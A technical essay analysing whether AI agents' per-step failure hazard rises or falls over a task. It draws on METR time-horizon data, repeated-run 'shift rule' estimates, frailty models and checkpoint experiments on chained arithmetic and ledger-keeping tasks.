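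Moss found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and calculated two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show the effect. If every task had the average difficulty for its length, the model would succeed 80% of the time on 21-minute tasks. For a task picked at random from those of a given length, the 80% horizon was only 0.8 minutes, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than the easy ones raise it.

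Moss first argued that METR reports something like the 21-minute figure and so overstates what agents can do. Readers connected with METR replied that its curves already pool hard and easy tasks of similar length, which makes them closer to the second definition. Moss agreed that the original description was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the size of the spread is uncertain.

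The pooled curve is flatter than the curve for tasks of typical difficulty. This flattening, the effect in Ord's footnote, is what matters for the hazard. Nobody in the exchange disputed that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for AI, and one of METR's defenders agreed that accounting for this variation would make the slopes steeper.

#### Errors in human time

The statistician suggested that Moss's spread was too large partly because it included errors in the human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the human time for 29% of METR's tasks is an expert's estimate instead of an average of measured times. The share is much higher among long tasks. In the discussion of Moss's post, the statistician said that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest. The statistician also recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measurement, only 60% of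 METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

Such errors reduce the spread in real difficulty needed to explain the data, but they do not restore the case for a declining hazard. Suppose a task that METR lists as one hour really takes a skilled person three. With a constant hazard of λ per minute, an agent completes it with probability exp(−λ × 180), the same as for a one-hour task with three times the hazard. If the listed times are too high for some tasks and too low for others by random factors, the success curve flattens and κ falls, just as with frailty, even if every task has the same constant hazard per minute of true human time.

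#### Differences between short and long tasks

Difficulty may also change systematically with length. METR built its suite from three collections that cover different ranges of human completion time, so comparing one-minute tasks with eight-hour tasks largely means comparing one collection with another.

Nguyen and Fithian found a clear sign of this when they estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time, without assuming the shape of the curve in advance. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If it showed survival over the course of a task, agents would hardly ever fail between the second minute and the thirtieth, and then would start failing again. It seems much more likely that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI as its 2-minute ones.

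Even a perfect Weibull curve could arise in this way. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, and all tasks of the same length have the same one, but longer tasks are easier per minute. If the hazard per minute is c × t^(−0.4), where t is the length of the whole task, the success rate is

S(t) = exp(−c × t^(−0.4) × t) = exp(−c × t^0.6).

The fitted shape is 0.6, although the hazard does not fall during any task. Instead, an eight-hour task has a little under half the hazard per minute of a one-hour task from start to finish. This would be unsurprising if long tasks contain more routine work.

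If longer tasks are harder per minute instead, the success curve is steeper than the hazard within any task would make it. Zhao's lower limit then fails too, and the true k could be below β, because the limit assumes the same mix of frailties at every length. Reading a success curve as the course of a single task also depends on the prefix assumption. The curve therefore neither proves nor rules out a declining hazard.

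### People on the same tasks

Hamilton's lowest value, about 0.37, is for people, and he suggested that they may be better than AI at correcting their errors. Ord had raised the same possibility in 2025. In METR's data, people had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard would predict 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the prediction for six hours.)

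Each AI curve describes one agent, but the human curve pools many people with different abilities. As Ord pointed out, the human curve could therefore fall slowly even if each person had a constant hazard. For example, with gamma frailty of variance 2, constant hazards that give a 50% success rate at an hour and a half give exactly 20% at 12 hours. That frailty would include differences between tasks as well as between people, so neither would have to be extreme.

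This simple mixture would need a variance of about 6 to reproduce Hamilton's κ of 0.37 at the 80% and 50% points, so it probably doesn't describe the whole human curve. But it explains most of what looks surprising about the long tasks. A lower κ for a group of people (0.37) than for a single agent (0.6 or 0.9) does not show that any person's hazard falls faster than an agent's.

Stronger people may also have worked on the harder tasks, which would raise human success on long tasks and flatten the curve further. ErnestScribbler (2026) raised this possibility in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and asked METR for the data needed to test it. ErnestScribbler also pointed out that METR's human times leave out failed attempts. Accounting for them lengthened the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%, so it could change the time scale of the human curve as well.

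A fairer comparison would use one person's results on many tasks, or at least a separate curve for each group of people with similar skill. Easy and hard tasks would still be mixed together, as they are for a single AI agent.

### Can other measurements identify the hazard?

Economists face the same problem when they have only one spell of unemployment per person. Zhao cites Elbers and Ridder (1982) and Heckman and Singer (1984), which showed that covariates can separate a real change in the hazard from hidden differences between people under certain conditions. A covariate has to multiply the hazard by the same factor throughout the spell and be unrelated to the hidden frailty. The frailty distribution also has to meet some condition, such as having a finite mean.

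The agent's identity could play this role in METR's data. Suppose we knew that agent B had twice the hazard of agent A at every moment of every task. Let H(t) be A's cumulative hazard on a task of length t and average frailty, so that B's is 2H(t). If B's success rate on 30-minute tasks equals A's on 60-minute tasks, then 2H(30) = H(60). The cumulative hazard doubles when the time doubles, as it would under a constant hazard. If B's success rate at 30 minutes matched A's at 45 minutes, the cumulative hazard would double in 15 more minutes instead of 30, so the hazard would be rising. A match at 90 minutes would mean it was falling.

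This works for any mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as both agents attempt the same mix. But nobody knows the factor of two. When two agents' success curves have the same slope and differ only in their horizons, any k in Zhao's range will fit both, with a different hazard ratio for each k. If A's horizon is twice B's, for example, the ratio is 2 when k = 1 and 4 when k = 2.

A finite mean helps because the hazard ratio can then be estimated from failure rates on very short tasks. When failures are rare, the failure rate is roughly proportional to the hazard, so B would fail about twice as often as A. But this estimate would require many short tasks, and METR warns that results at very high success rates are especially sensitive to broken tasks. The same tasks would also have to be hard for both agents, but one may be better at debugging and the other at training models.

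With repeated runs, the ratio does not have to be estimated. If one agent attempts the same task twice and the runs are independent, the probability that both succeed is exp(−2ZH(t)), the same as for a single run with exactly twice the hazard.

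## What do repeated runs of the same task reveal?

Suppose an agent solves half of all one-hour tasks. If these tasks are all equally hard for it, every run is a coin flip, and two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it instead always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half, both runs succeed 50% of the time. The single-run success rate is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires running the same task more than once.

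Pass², the probability that two separate runs of the same task both succeed, can distinguish between explanations that fit a success curve equally well. The table below compares four ways to produce the curve S(t) = 1/(1 + t/60), with t in minutes. The last column is the chance that six runs of a one-hour task all end the same way.

| What produces the curve | pass² at one hour | Second run succeeds if the first did | Six runs agree |
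|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of the same length are equally hard, and the hazard falls within each | 25% | 50% | 3% |
| Tasks differ, and each has a constant hazard (k = 1) | 33% | 67% | 29% |
| Tasks differ more, and each has a rising hazard (k = 2) | 41% | 83% | 62% |
| The agent always or never solves a task | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The 33% comes from the previous section's mixture of constant hazards, in which the agent's chance p of solving a one-hour task is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The average of p is then 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3.

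If the hazard rises during a task, success falls more steeply with length among tasks of the same difficulty. The overall curve can then stay just as flat only if tasks differ more in difficulty, which makes runs of the same task agree more often. So when runs agree more often, differences between tasks account for more of the curve's flatness, and there is less need for a falling hazard to explain it.

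### The shift rule

As before, let a task of length t have the cumulative hazard Z × (t/s)^k, where Z is the task's frailty and has the same distribution at every length. One run succeeds with probability exp(−Z × (t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k), and the 2 can be moved inside the bracket:

2 × (t/s)^k = (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k.

Two runs of a task of length t are therefore exactly as hard as one run of an equally frail task of length 2^(1/k) × t. This is true for every value of Z, so it is also true on average over all tasks:

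pass²(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

Zhao derives this rule and extends it to any number of runs r by replacing 2^(1/k) with r^(1/k). On a logarithmic time axis, the pass² curve is the single-run curve shifted left, and the size of the shift gives k.

With a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to survive two separate hours as two hours in a row, so pass² at one hour equals single-run success at two hours. If the hazard rises, an agent that survives the first hour of a two-hour task is more likely to fail in the second. Succeeding at two separate one-hour runs is then easier than succeeding at one two-hour run, and with k = 2 it is as likely as succeeding at one 85-minute run. If the hazard falls with k = 0.5, it is as likely as succeeding at one four-hour run.

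The distribution of Z, which was the obstacle in the previous section, no longer appears. Any k at or above the slope of the curve could fit there because nobody knew how much the tasks differed.

Inferring the direction of the hazard does not require the Weibull form either. Zhao proves that if the average hazard since the start of a task never rises, the matching length is at least 2t, whatever the frailties. A matching length below 2t therefore means that the hazard rises at some point, though not necessarily throughout. In the first row of the table, the matching length for one hour is three hours, because S(180) = 25%.

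Pass² can be estimated from six runs by counting pairs of runs. If four of the six succeed, 6 of the 15 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate is 40%. Squaring the success rate would give 44%, which is too high because it also pairs each successful run with itself. Zhao fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rates, then slides the curve along the time axis until it matches the average rate of successful pairs. The distance it moves, measured in doublings of human time, is 1/k. The hazard is rising if 1/k is below 1 and falling if it is above 1.

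### How often do runs agree?

Nguyen and Fithian examined repeated runs by 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks and found that in 83% of the sets of runs, where each set is one model's runs of one task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If a model had the same chance of success on every task of a given length and its runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

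The informative tasks are those near an agent's 50% horizon, where the table gives 29% for constant hazards and 62% for k = 2. The 83% figure covers tasks of every length, so it does not show which value is more accurate.

Some of this agreement is specific to one AI. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives every task a difficulty and every AI an ability, but it still needs an extra correlation between one AI's runs of the same task. A single ability score cannot show, for example, that an AI is good at debugging but bad at training classifiers. This doesn't undermine the shift rule, which applies to one agent at a time, so a task's frailty can include whatever makes the task hard for that agent.

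Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose a simple check for such hidden differences, which is to compare pass² with the square of the single-run success rate. If p varies between tasks, the gap is

average of p² − (average of p)² = variance of p,

which is zero only if p is the same for every task. In the four rows of the table, the gap is 0, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.25. Tran-Truong and Le generalise this to any number of runs, but they tested their methods on simulated records only.

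*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in the results that comes from differences between tasks. For the four rows, it is 0%, 33%, 66% and 100%.

Neither measure alone gives the direction of the hazard, because the same amount of disagreement can occur with a steep success curve or a flat one. To find the direction, the shift rule compares the gap with how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

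High agreement on METR's tasks also does not mean that agents are consistent everywhere. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds with the chance that all succeed, and finds a substantial gap for every model it covers. There would be no gap if an agent solved each task either every time or never.

### What METR's repeated runs show

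Zhao applied the shift rule to METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs for Time Horizon 1.0 and 24,008 for Time Horizon 1.1. The two releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they are not independent tests. Zhao kept every model that had attempted at least 60 tasks two or more times each, which left 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer one.

None of these models showed a declining hazard. Zhao repeated the analysis with different selections of tasks and different weights, which gave 626 usable estimates of 1/k, each for one model in one version of the analysis. None had a 95% interval entirely above 1. Many of the estimates reuse the same runs, and some intervals are wide, so these results do not rule out a decline.

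For the strongest agents, the evidence suggests a rising hazard. Zhao defines frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The older release has five and the newer one has ten. The next table shows how many of these models have an interval for 1/k entirely below 1, which implies k above 1. The denominators exclude models with too little data.

| Version of the analysis | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
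|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Without the shortest collection of tasks; only the HCAST collection; METR's weights | 5 of 5 each | 9 of 10 each |
| Only tasks of 2 minutes or more; only tasks with a single version; no cloned tasks | 5 of 5 each | 8 of 10 each |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of 8 minutes or more; runs with fatal errors included | 4 of 5 each | 9 of 10 each |
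| Only tasks of up to 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

In the main analysis, estimates of k for the frontier models range from 2.2 to 4.1 on Time Horizon 1.0 and from 1.3 to 2.8 on Time Horizon 1.1. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5 has a single-run horizon of 241 minutes and an estimated k of 2.2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.8. By the shift rule, two runs should both succeed half the time on tasks of about 175 minutes, compared with 120 minutes under a constant hazard.

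GPT-5's estimate was 3.7 on the older suite. The two intervals overlap, but the estimate changed so much that the direction of the hazard is a safer conclusion than the exact value of k.

#### Measured and estimated human times

The result is much weaker when the analysis includes only tasks for which METR timed people. None of the ten frontier models in the newer release then has an interval entirely below 1. A lack of data may be one reason, since METR timed people on few of its longest tasks, so this analysis drops most of the tasks that frontier models find difficult.

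But the estimates also changed. Across all eligible models in the newer release, not just the frontier ones, the median of 1/k is 0.66 in the main analysis, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times, which is almost exactly a constant hazard. Oddly, both halves of the data give a higher value than the whole, although the sets of models differ slightly.

Mixing two kinds of tasks could cause this. If tasks with estimated times are harder or easier than other tasks of the same listed length, and more common among long tasks, the pooled success curve has the wrong slope for the shift rule. In Zhao's invented examples, such mixing turns a true 1/k of 0.5 into 0.70 or 0.32, depending on the mix. Zhao has not established whether mixing, errors in the human times or something else is responsible, so the evidence for a rising hazard on the newer suite still depends on pooling tasks that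 may not be comparable.

#### Three runs, four runs and another method

Groups of three runs can test the rule, because the shift from S to pass³ should imply the same k as the shift from S to pass². Zhao found that the two estimates of k differed significantly for 5 of 20 models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one, but for only one of the 15 frontier cases. The frailty model is therefore probably too simple for some of the weaker agents.

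According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's preprint *The reliability gap* (October 2026) finds that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is on average 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon on the older suite and 2.39 times shorter on the newer one. An agent with a four-hour horizon would then have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of about an hour and 45 minutes.

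Merlet Echavarría presents the ratio as a gap between what agents can do once and what they can do reliably. By the shift rule, though, the ratio is 4^(1/k), so a constant hazard would produce a much larger gap, a factor of 4. Ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to a k of about 1.6. The averages cover many models, so they do not show whether any particular model has a rising hazard.

*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. According to Zhao, it uses METR's repeated runs to estimate the whole distribution of task frailty without assuming its form, and finds Weibull shapes above 1. Zhao learned of the submission only after posting a first version of the reanalysis. Their agreement makes a statistical mistake less likely, but both use METR's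 data, so problems in the data could affect both. In a few simulations Zhao ran, the submission's method tended to overestimate the shape, and two of its four intervals missed the true value.

The submission points out that reading k as the shape of the hazard within a task still requires the prefix assumption, which can fail. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but that longer tasks are harder from the first minute, with a hazard proportional to the square root of the task's length. The cumulative hazard at the end of a task of length t is then proportional to t × t^0.5 = t^1.5, so the estimated k is 1.5 even though no task becomes more dangerous as it goes on. Repeated runs cannot reveal this, because all runs of a task have the same length.

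### What could bias the estimate?

#### Correlated runs

The shift rule assumes that runs of a given task are independent. If an evaluator launches several runs together while a server is slow, they may all fail because of it. The runs then agree more often than they would from the task's difficulty alone, so the estimate of k is too high. In Zhao's example with a true k of 2, an extra correlation of 0.1 between runs raises the estimate to 2.7, while a correlation of −0.1 lowers it to 1.6. Tran-Truong and Le's check has the same weakness, since shared conditions such as the state of a cache widen the gap just as differences in difficulty do.

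To reduce this problem, Zhao grouped runs by their starting times and compared only runs from different groups. All five frontier models on the older suite still had intervals below 1. On the newer suite, only five frontier models had enough pairs of runs from different groups, and three of those models had intervals below 1.

Zhao also calculated that the leftover correlation would have to be large to turn the frontier estimates into constant hazards, between 0.57 and 0.77 on the older suite and between 0.26 and 0.65 on the newer one. Comparing pairs from the same batch with pairs from different batches gave an upper limit of 0.07 for frontier models on the newer suite, well below the required range. On the older suite the limit was 0.82, which excludes very little, so the comparison between batches matters more there. That comparison cannot detect a fault that persisted through every batch,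 such as a badly configured tool that made one task fail each time.

#### Selective reruns

Estimating pass² requires tasks with at least two runs, so the estimate can depend on which tasks evaluators choose to repeat. Suppose hazards are constant, so the true k is 1. If a task's chance of being repeated equals the agent's chance of failing it, the estimated k is 0.87. If it equals the agent's chance of success, the estimate is 0.58. In both examples the constant hazard appears to fall, though other selection patterns could make it appear to rise. Giving every task the same number of runs, regardless of results, avoids the problem.

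#### Errors in human time

Errors in the listed human times can also affect the estimate, and the effect depends on how the errors arise. If METR's recorded time is the true time multiplied by a random error, the recorded times are more spread out than the true ones. This stretches the success and pass² curves along the time axis and increases the horizontal distance between them. The estimate of 1/k is then too large, which makes a rising hazard harder to detect.

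The error in an expert's guess may behave differently. If the expert gives a typical time for a kind of task and the true times vary around it, the error acts as task frailty, which the shift rule accounts for.

Zhao tried a correction that assumes errors of the stretching kind. It raised the k implied by the median frontier estimate from 1.9 to 2.3 on the newer suite and from 2.6 to 2.9 on the older one. If the errors are mostly like the expert's, this correction is too large. Since METR uses both measurements and estimates, the true k could lie anywhere between the uncorrected and corrected values.

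#### Filtering by outcome

Benchmark designers sometimes remove tasks that every model solves or that none does, because they don't help rank models. Runs agree most on these tasks, so removing them makes the remaining runs look more like coin flips, which pushes the estimate towards a falling hazard. In Zhao's simulations based on METR's tasks, filtering raised 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, enough to give an estimated k of about 0.8 when the hazard is actually constant. Without filtering, the error was at most 0.02. Zhao therefore reports the filtered results only for comparison and leaves them out of the counts above.

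### Frailty that belongs to a single run

Repeating a task removes only the frailty that its runs share. Suppose that all tasks are equally hard, but that each run has its own frailty W, because an agent may happen to pick a good approach in one run and a poor one in the next. Every run has a constant hazard of W/60 per minute, and W follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. A single run of length t succeeds with probability

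average of exp(−W × t/60) = 1/(1 + t/60),

which is the same success curve as before. But the second run draws a new W, so its result does not depend on the first. At one hour, pass² is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which equals single-run success at three hours. The shift rule then gives 2^(1/k) = 3, or k = 0.63. This looks like a falling hazard, even though no run's hazard changes.

The derivation breaks down at the step that doubled the frailty. Two runs of the same task with frailties W₁ and W₂ both succeed with probability

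exp(−Z × (W₁ + W₂) × H(t)),

where Z is the task's frailty and H(t) is the cumulative baseline hazard. The task's frailty counts twice, as the rule requires. The run frailties add up instead, and an unusually fragile run will often be paired with a sturdier one. The sum W₁ + W₂ therefore varies less than 2W would, and two runs both succeed less often than the rule assumes.

If only end-of-task results are recorded, even a thousand runs of each task would not distinguish run frailty from learning. They would only give a very precise estimate of p, the agent's chance of completing the task, and p can be the same under both explanations. In the example above, p is 50% for every one-hour task. It would also be 50% if all runs were identical and each had a hazard of 1/(60 + t) that fell because the agent learned.

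However, run frailty can bias the result only toward a falling hazard, so mixing runs whose hazards are constant or falling never produces a rising pooled hazard. If METR's estimates of k above 1 are right and the prefix assumption holds, the hazard must rise over time in at least some runs. An estimate below 1 would not show that agents learn, because differences between runs could also produce it.

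Run frailty may also hide much of a rise in hazard. Suppose every run's hazard rises steadily, with k = 2 and cumulative hazard W × (t/60)², where W is distributed as before. If all tasks are equally hard, single-run success is 1/(1 + (t/60)²). Applying the shift rule then gives a k of 1.7 at 30 minutes, 1.3 at one hour and 0.8 at two hours. The same runs would seem to have a rising hazard on short tasks and a falling one on long tasks.

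This limit matters most in long business simulations, where every run usually faces the same task. Running one simulated shop a hundred more times makes the life table more accurate, but it doesn't make selection between runs any easier to separate from learning within them. Running an agent twice in each of many differently seeded worlds would help a little, because both runs would share any hidden feature fixed by the seed, such as which suppliers are honest. The shift rule could account for that part of the frailty, but not for the lasting effects of a supplier that the agent happened to choose in only one of the two runs.

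## Do an agent's steps get safer or riskier as a run goes on?

On simple, repetitive tasks where researchers have scored every step, language models tend to make more errors as a run goes on. Agents that keep working in one session learn from earlier tasks, but this has improved their speed more than their success rate. Both findings come from experiments that examine steps within a run or change what the agent carries forward, because results recorded only at the end of a task can't show when failure was most likely.

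### Why end-of-task results are not enough

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 50% of 48-step tasks. Under the prefix assumption, 90% of the longer runs are still correct after 24 steps. About 56% of those must then get through the second half to give the 50% overall success rate. The failure rate therefore appears to rise from 10% in the first half to about 44% in the second.

But the first 24 steps may be harder when they are the start of a longer task. If only 71% of the longer runs are correct after 24 steps, and 71% of those get through the rest, the overall success rate is again 50%. Both halves are then equally risky, even though the end-of-task results are the same.

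Zhao proves that this problem is general. If an agent's chance of completing a task never rises with the task's length, one can draw a single falling curve through the chances at each length and treat it as the survival curve of one long run. An imaginary agent with that survival curve satisfies the prefix assumption and produces the same end-of-task results as the real agent, so no statistic calculated from those results can distinguish the two.

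End-of-task results can contradict the prefix assumption in special cases. An agent that succeeds more often on longer tasks would contradict it, because a run can't pass step 48 without passing step 24. So would an agent that always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never the other half, but has a 50% chance on every 48-step task. Its average success is 50% at both lengths, so under the assumption the mix of easy and hard tasks can't have changed and pass² should stay at 50%, but it falls to 25%. The most plausible violation, in which longer tasks have harder first steps, usually can't be detected this way because it only makes success fall more steeply with length.

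To detect it, an evaluator has to use tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and record whether each run is still correct at the same checkpoint, such as step 24.

### The same steps in a short task and a long one

Zhao ran four experiments of this kind on chained arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, a and b, and has to report every value of

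x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k.

All values stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic never gets harder. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, with the same starting number and coefficients. Each experiment used 100 new instances, and the model attempted each instance eight times at each length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers. The fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with 48 and 96 steps, because that model made too few mistakes on shorter tasks.

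In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Runs did worse on the longer task for 65 of the 100 instances, better for 17 and the same for 18. The same effect appeared in the other experiments.

| Experiment | Lengths | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps (percentage points) | 95% interval |
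|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| 2: Qwen3-8B, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| 2: Qwen3-8B, less random settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| 3: Qwen3-8B, less random settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| 4: gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

The prefix assumption therefore fails on this task. With the less random settings in the second experiment, the loss was close to zero over the first six steps and 2 points by step 18. Most of the loss came in steps 19 to 24. Among runs that were still correct after step 18, 13.4% failed during those six steps when the steps were in the middle of a long task, compared with 1.8% when they were the end of a short one.

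Unfinished answers don't fully explain the gpt-oss-20b result. At length 96, 69 of its 800 runs gave no readable answer, and Zhao counted them as failures. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the loss would still be at least 22.8 points.

#### Longer lists

A longer task gives the model more to read and more to write. In the third experiment, Zhao separated the two effects by supplying all 48 pairs of coefficients but asking only for the first 24 values. Lengthening the lists lowered the score by 11.5 points. With the longer lists, asking for 48 values instead of 24 lowered it by another 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. An added sentence telling the model to stop at 24 seemed to raise the score by 3.3 points, so the net drop was 9.5 points.

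For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points (about 54%), and asking for more values accounted for 11.4. The longer lists were therefore the largest part of the effect for both models, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt for Qwen3-8B.

Qwen3-8B may have used coefficients from the wrong positions in the lists. Of 100 first errors between steps 19 and 24 of a 48-step task, 74 matched the result of using a coefficient one or two places away. But many errors also match coefficients five or six places away by coincidence, and Zhao devised this check after seeing the data. Longer lists also led the model to write about 42% more, so the extra reasoning may have caused the errors instead.

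This matters for the estimates of k above 1 that Zhao obtained from METR's repeated runs. Zhao applied the same method to end-of-task results from the first arithmetic experiment and got a k of about 7.4, while checkpoints inside the 48-step runs gave about 3.8. The end-of-task estimate was correctly above 1 but far too high. The estimates from METR's runs may be too high for the same reason if METR's longer tasks also give the agent more to read at the start.

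The arithmetic task is not agentic, though, because the model answers a single prompt without tools or feedback. It therefore has no opportunity to discover and correct a mistake. Nobody has yet run the same test on agent tasks with matching first steps.

#### Inside one run

Researchers can also use checkpoints to compare the two halves of the same runs, without assuming anything about shorter tasks. If an instance's hazard never rises, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For example, a model with a 70% chance of passing the first half should pass both halves at least 49% of the time.

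Qwen3-8B fell short of this minimum by 50 to 63 percentage points, depending on the experiment, and gpt-oss-20b by 13. So for at least some instances, the hazard must have built up faster in the second half. The test does not show that this happened for most instances, or that the hazard rose at every step. But differences between runs can't explain the result, because selection makes a pooled hazard fall.

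The later steps are not harder in themselves. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, between 1.4% and 4.6% of runs failed in each block of six steps, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task. The new task had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning, and either change could explain the recovery. In practice, restarting this way would work only if someone could check the value at step 24 first.

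#### Splitting a long task

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, also found that splitting helps. They asked five models to repeat an operation N times in one answer, such as replacing each letter of a string with the next in the alphabet. An answer counted as a failure if it contained any error. Accuracy stayed high for short answers and then dropped sharply, reaching 50% at anywhere from 7 to 344 repetitions. A constant error rate per step fit none of the 19 combinations of model and task.

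Their preferred curve is

success rate = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1)),

where β₀ is the error rate for a single step and α, which is above 1, makes that rate grow with N. But N is the length of the whole answer, so the curve has the same limitation as other end-of-task results.

If errors had a constant rate per step, passing two halves separately would be exactly as hard as passing the whole. But when Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compute products of long strings of quantum operators, splitting the job in two raised the length at which it succeeded half the time from about 80 operators to 136. Splitting the job in three raised it to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it made mistakes when recombining the parts.

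### Errors that cause more errors

A run may also become riskier because of its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The event counted is a wrong addition at a given turn, even if the total was already wrong, so runs continue after an error. Per-turn accuracy fell as runs went on.

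To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The smaller models also lost some accuracy when the history contained no errors, which is an effect of length alone. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse when it did.

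The experimenters chose where to put the errors, so the runs with more errors were no weaker to begin with. The effect of earlier errors on later ones is what Heckman called true state dependence, but it works in the opposite direction from learning. It also creates acquired frailty, because two identical runs have different hazards once one of them makes an unlucky mistake.

How mistakes affect the pooled hazard depends on when they happen. If they can happen at any step, the pooled hazard rises as damaged runs accumulate, as in Vaupel and Yashin's model of hidden damage. If they could happen only in the first few steps, the pooled hazard would rise briefly and then fall. The fall would look like learning, but it would come from selection, as damaged runs failed and left the pool.

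Earlier errors do not make every model less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each addition from scratch. Most current agents reason this way. Removing older turns from the context also helped models that did not reason before answering.

Mistakes in real agent tasks may be harder to recover from, since they can change the environment as well as the context. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that repeated earlier mistakes contributed to roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These judgments are subjective and cover only failed runs. Successful runs may have contained similar mistakes.

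### Different failures, different hazards

The same run can become riskier in one respect and stay safe in another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps without written reasoning. At each step it had to number the record, copy a code, add two numbers and recognise any code that had appeared before. Serval scored the four tasks separately and treated the first error of each kind as a separate event.

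In 20 runs, the hazard of misjudging whether a code was a repeat rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49%, and there were no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. A second set of 20 runs on another machine gave nearly the same results.

Much of the rise comes from the work getting harder. Repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late in the run, and the model often missed them. It did not become more likely to miss codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps. But it also began to report new codes as repeats later in the run, when it had many more codes to confuse with one another. This happened once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

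Even the perfect numbering was fragile. When Serval put irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier numbers, and all 20 runs carried on from the wrong number. A reminder of the true number before each record returned the runs to the correct count within two steps.

Larger versions of the model failed in a different pattern. Of 20 runs with Qwen3-32B, five made some kind of error in the first 25 steps and six never made one, whereas only two of the 8B model's runs did either. Pooling such a mixture of runs produces a falling hazard. Since Serval had turned off the random choice of words, the runs probably differed because some ledgers were harder than others.

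In the marshmallow experiment, the event is a choice to stop waiting, which is not an error in the same sense. The pooled hazard drops after the first step, but Bogdanov and colleagues found that the pattern depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of risk near the end.

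Selection can also lower the hazard for a single model, because conditions differed between its runs. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving up at any step by 8.65.

Selection may also affect the reasons that agents give for failing. Bogdanov and colleagues report that agents cited impulse or craving in 43% of early failures and 16% of late ones, while fatigue became more common. The models that fail early also tend to cite impulse whenever they fail, so the shift may partly reflect which models are left rather than agents getting tired of waiting.

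### Do agents learn within a run?

To detect learning, researchers can compare an agent that keeps its memory with the same agent after a reset. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) defines the benefit of experience at task t as

ΔP(t) = success rate with memory kept − success rate after a reset.

The best experiment for this comparison is in *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026). Three models worked through up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 coding tasks in one session, keeping their conversation and files. They also attempted every task in a fresh session. The long session continued whether or not the agent solved a task, so weak sessions did not drop out. The paper compares success on the same tasks in both settings, which removes differences in difficulty. Any gap between the two success rates should therefore come from what the agent carried forward.

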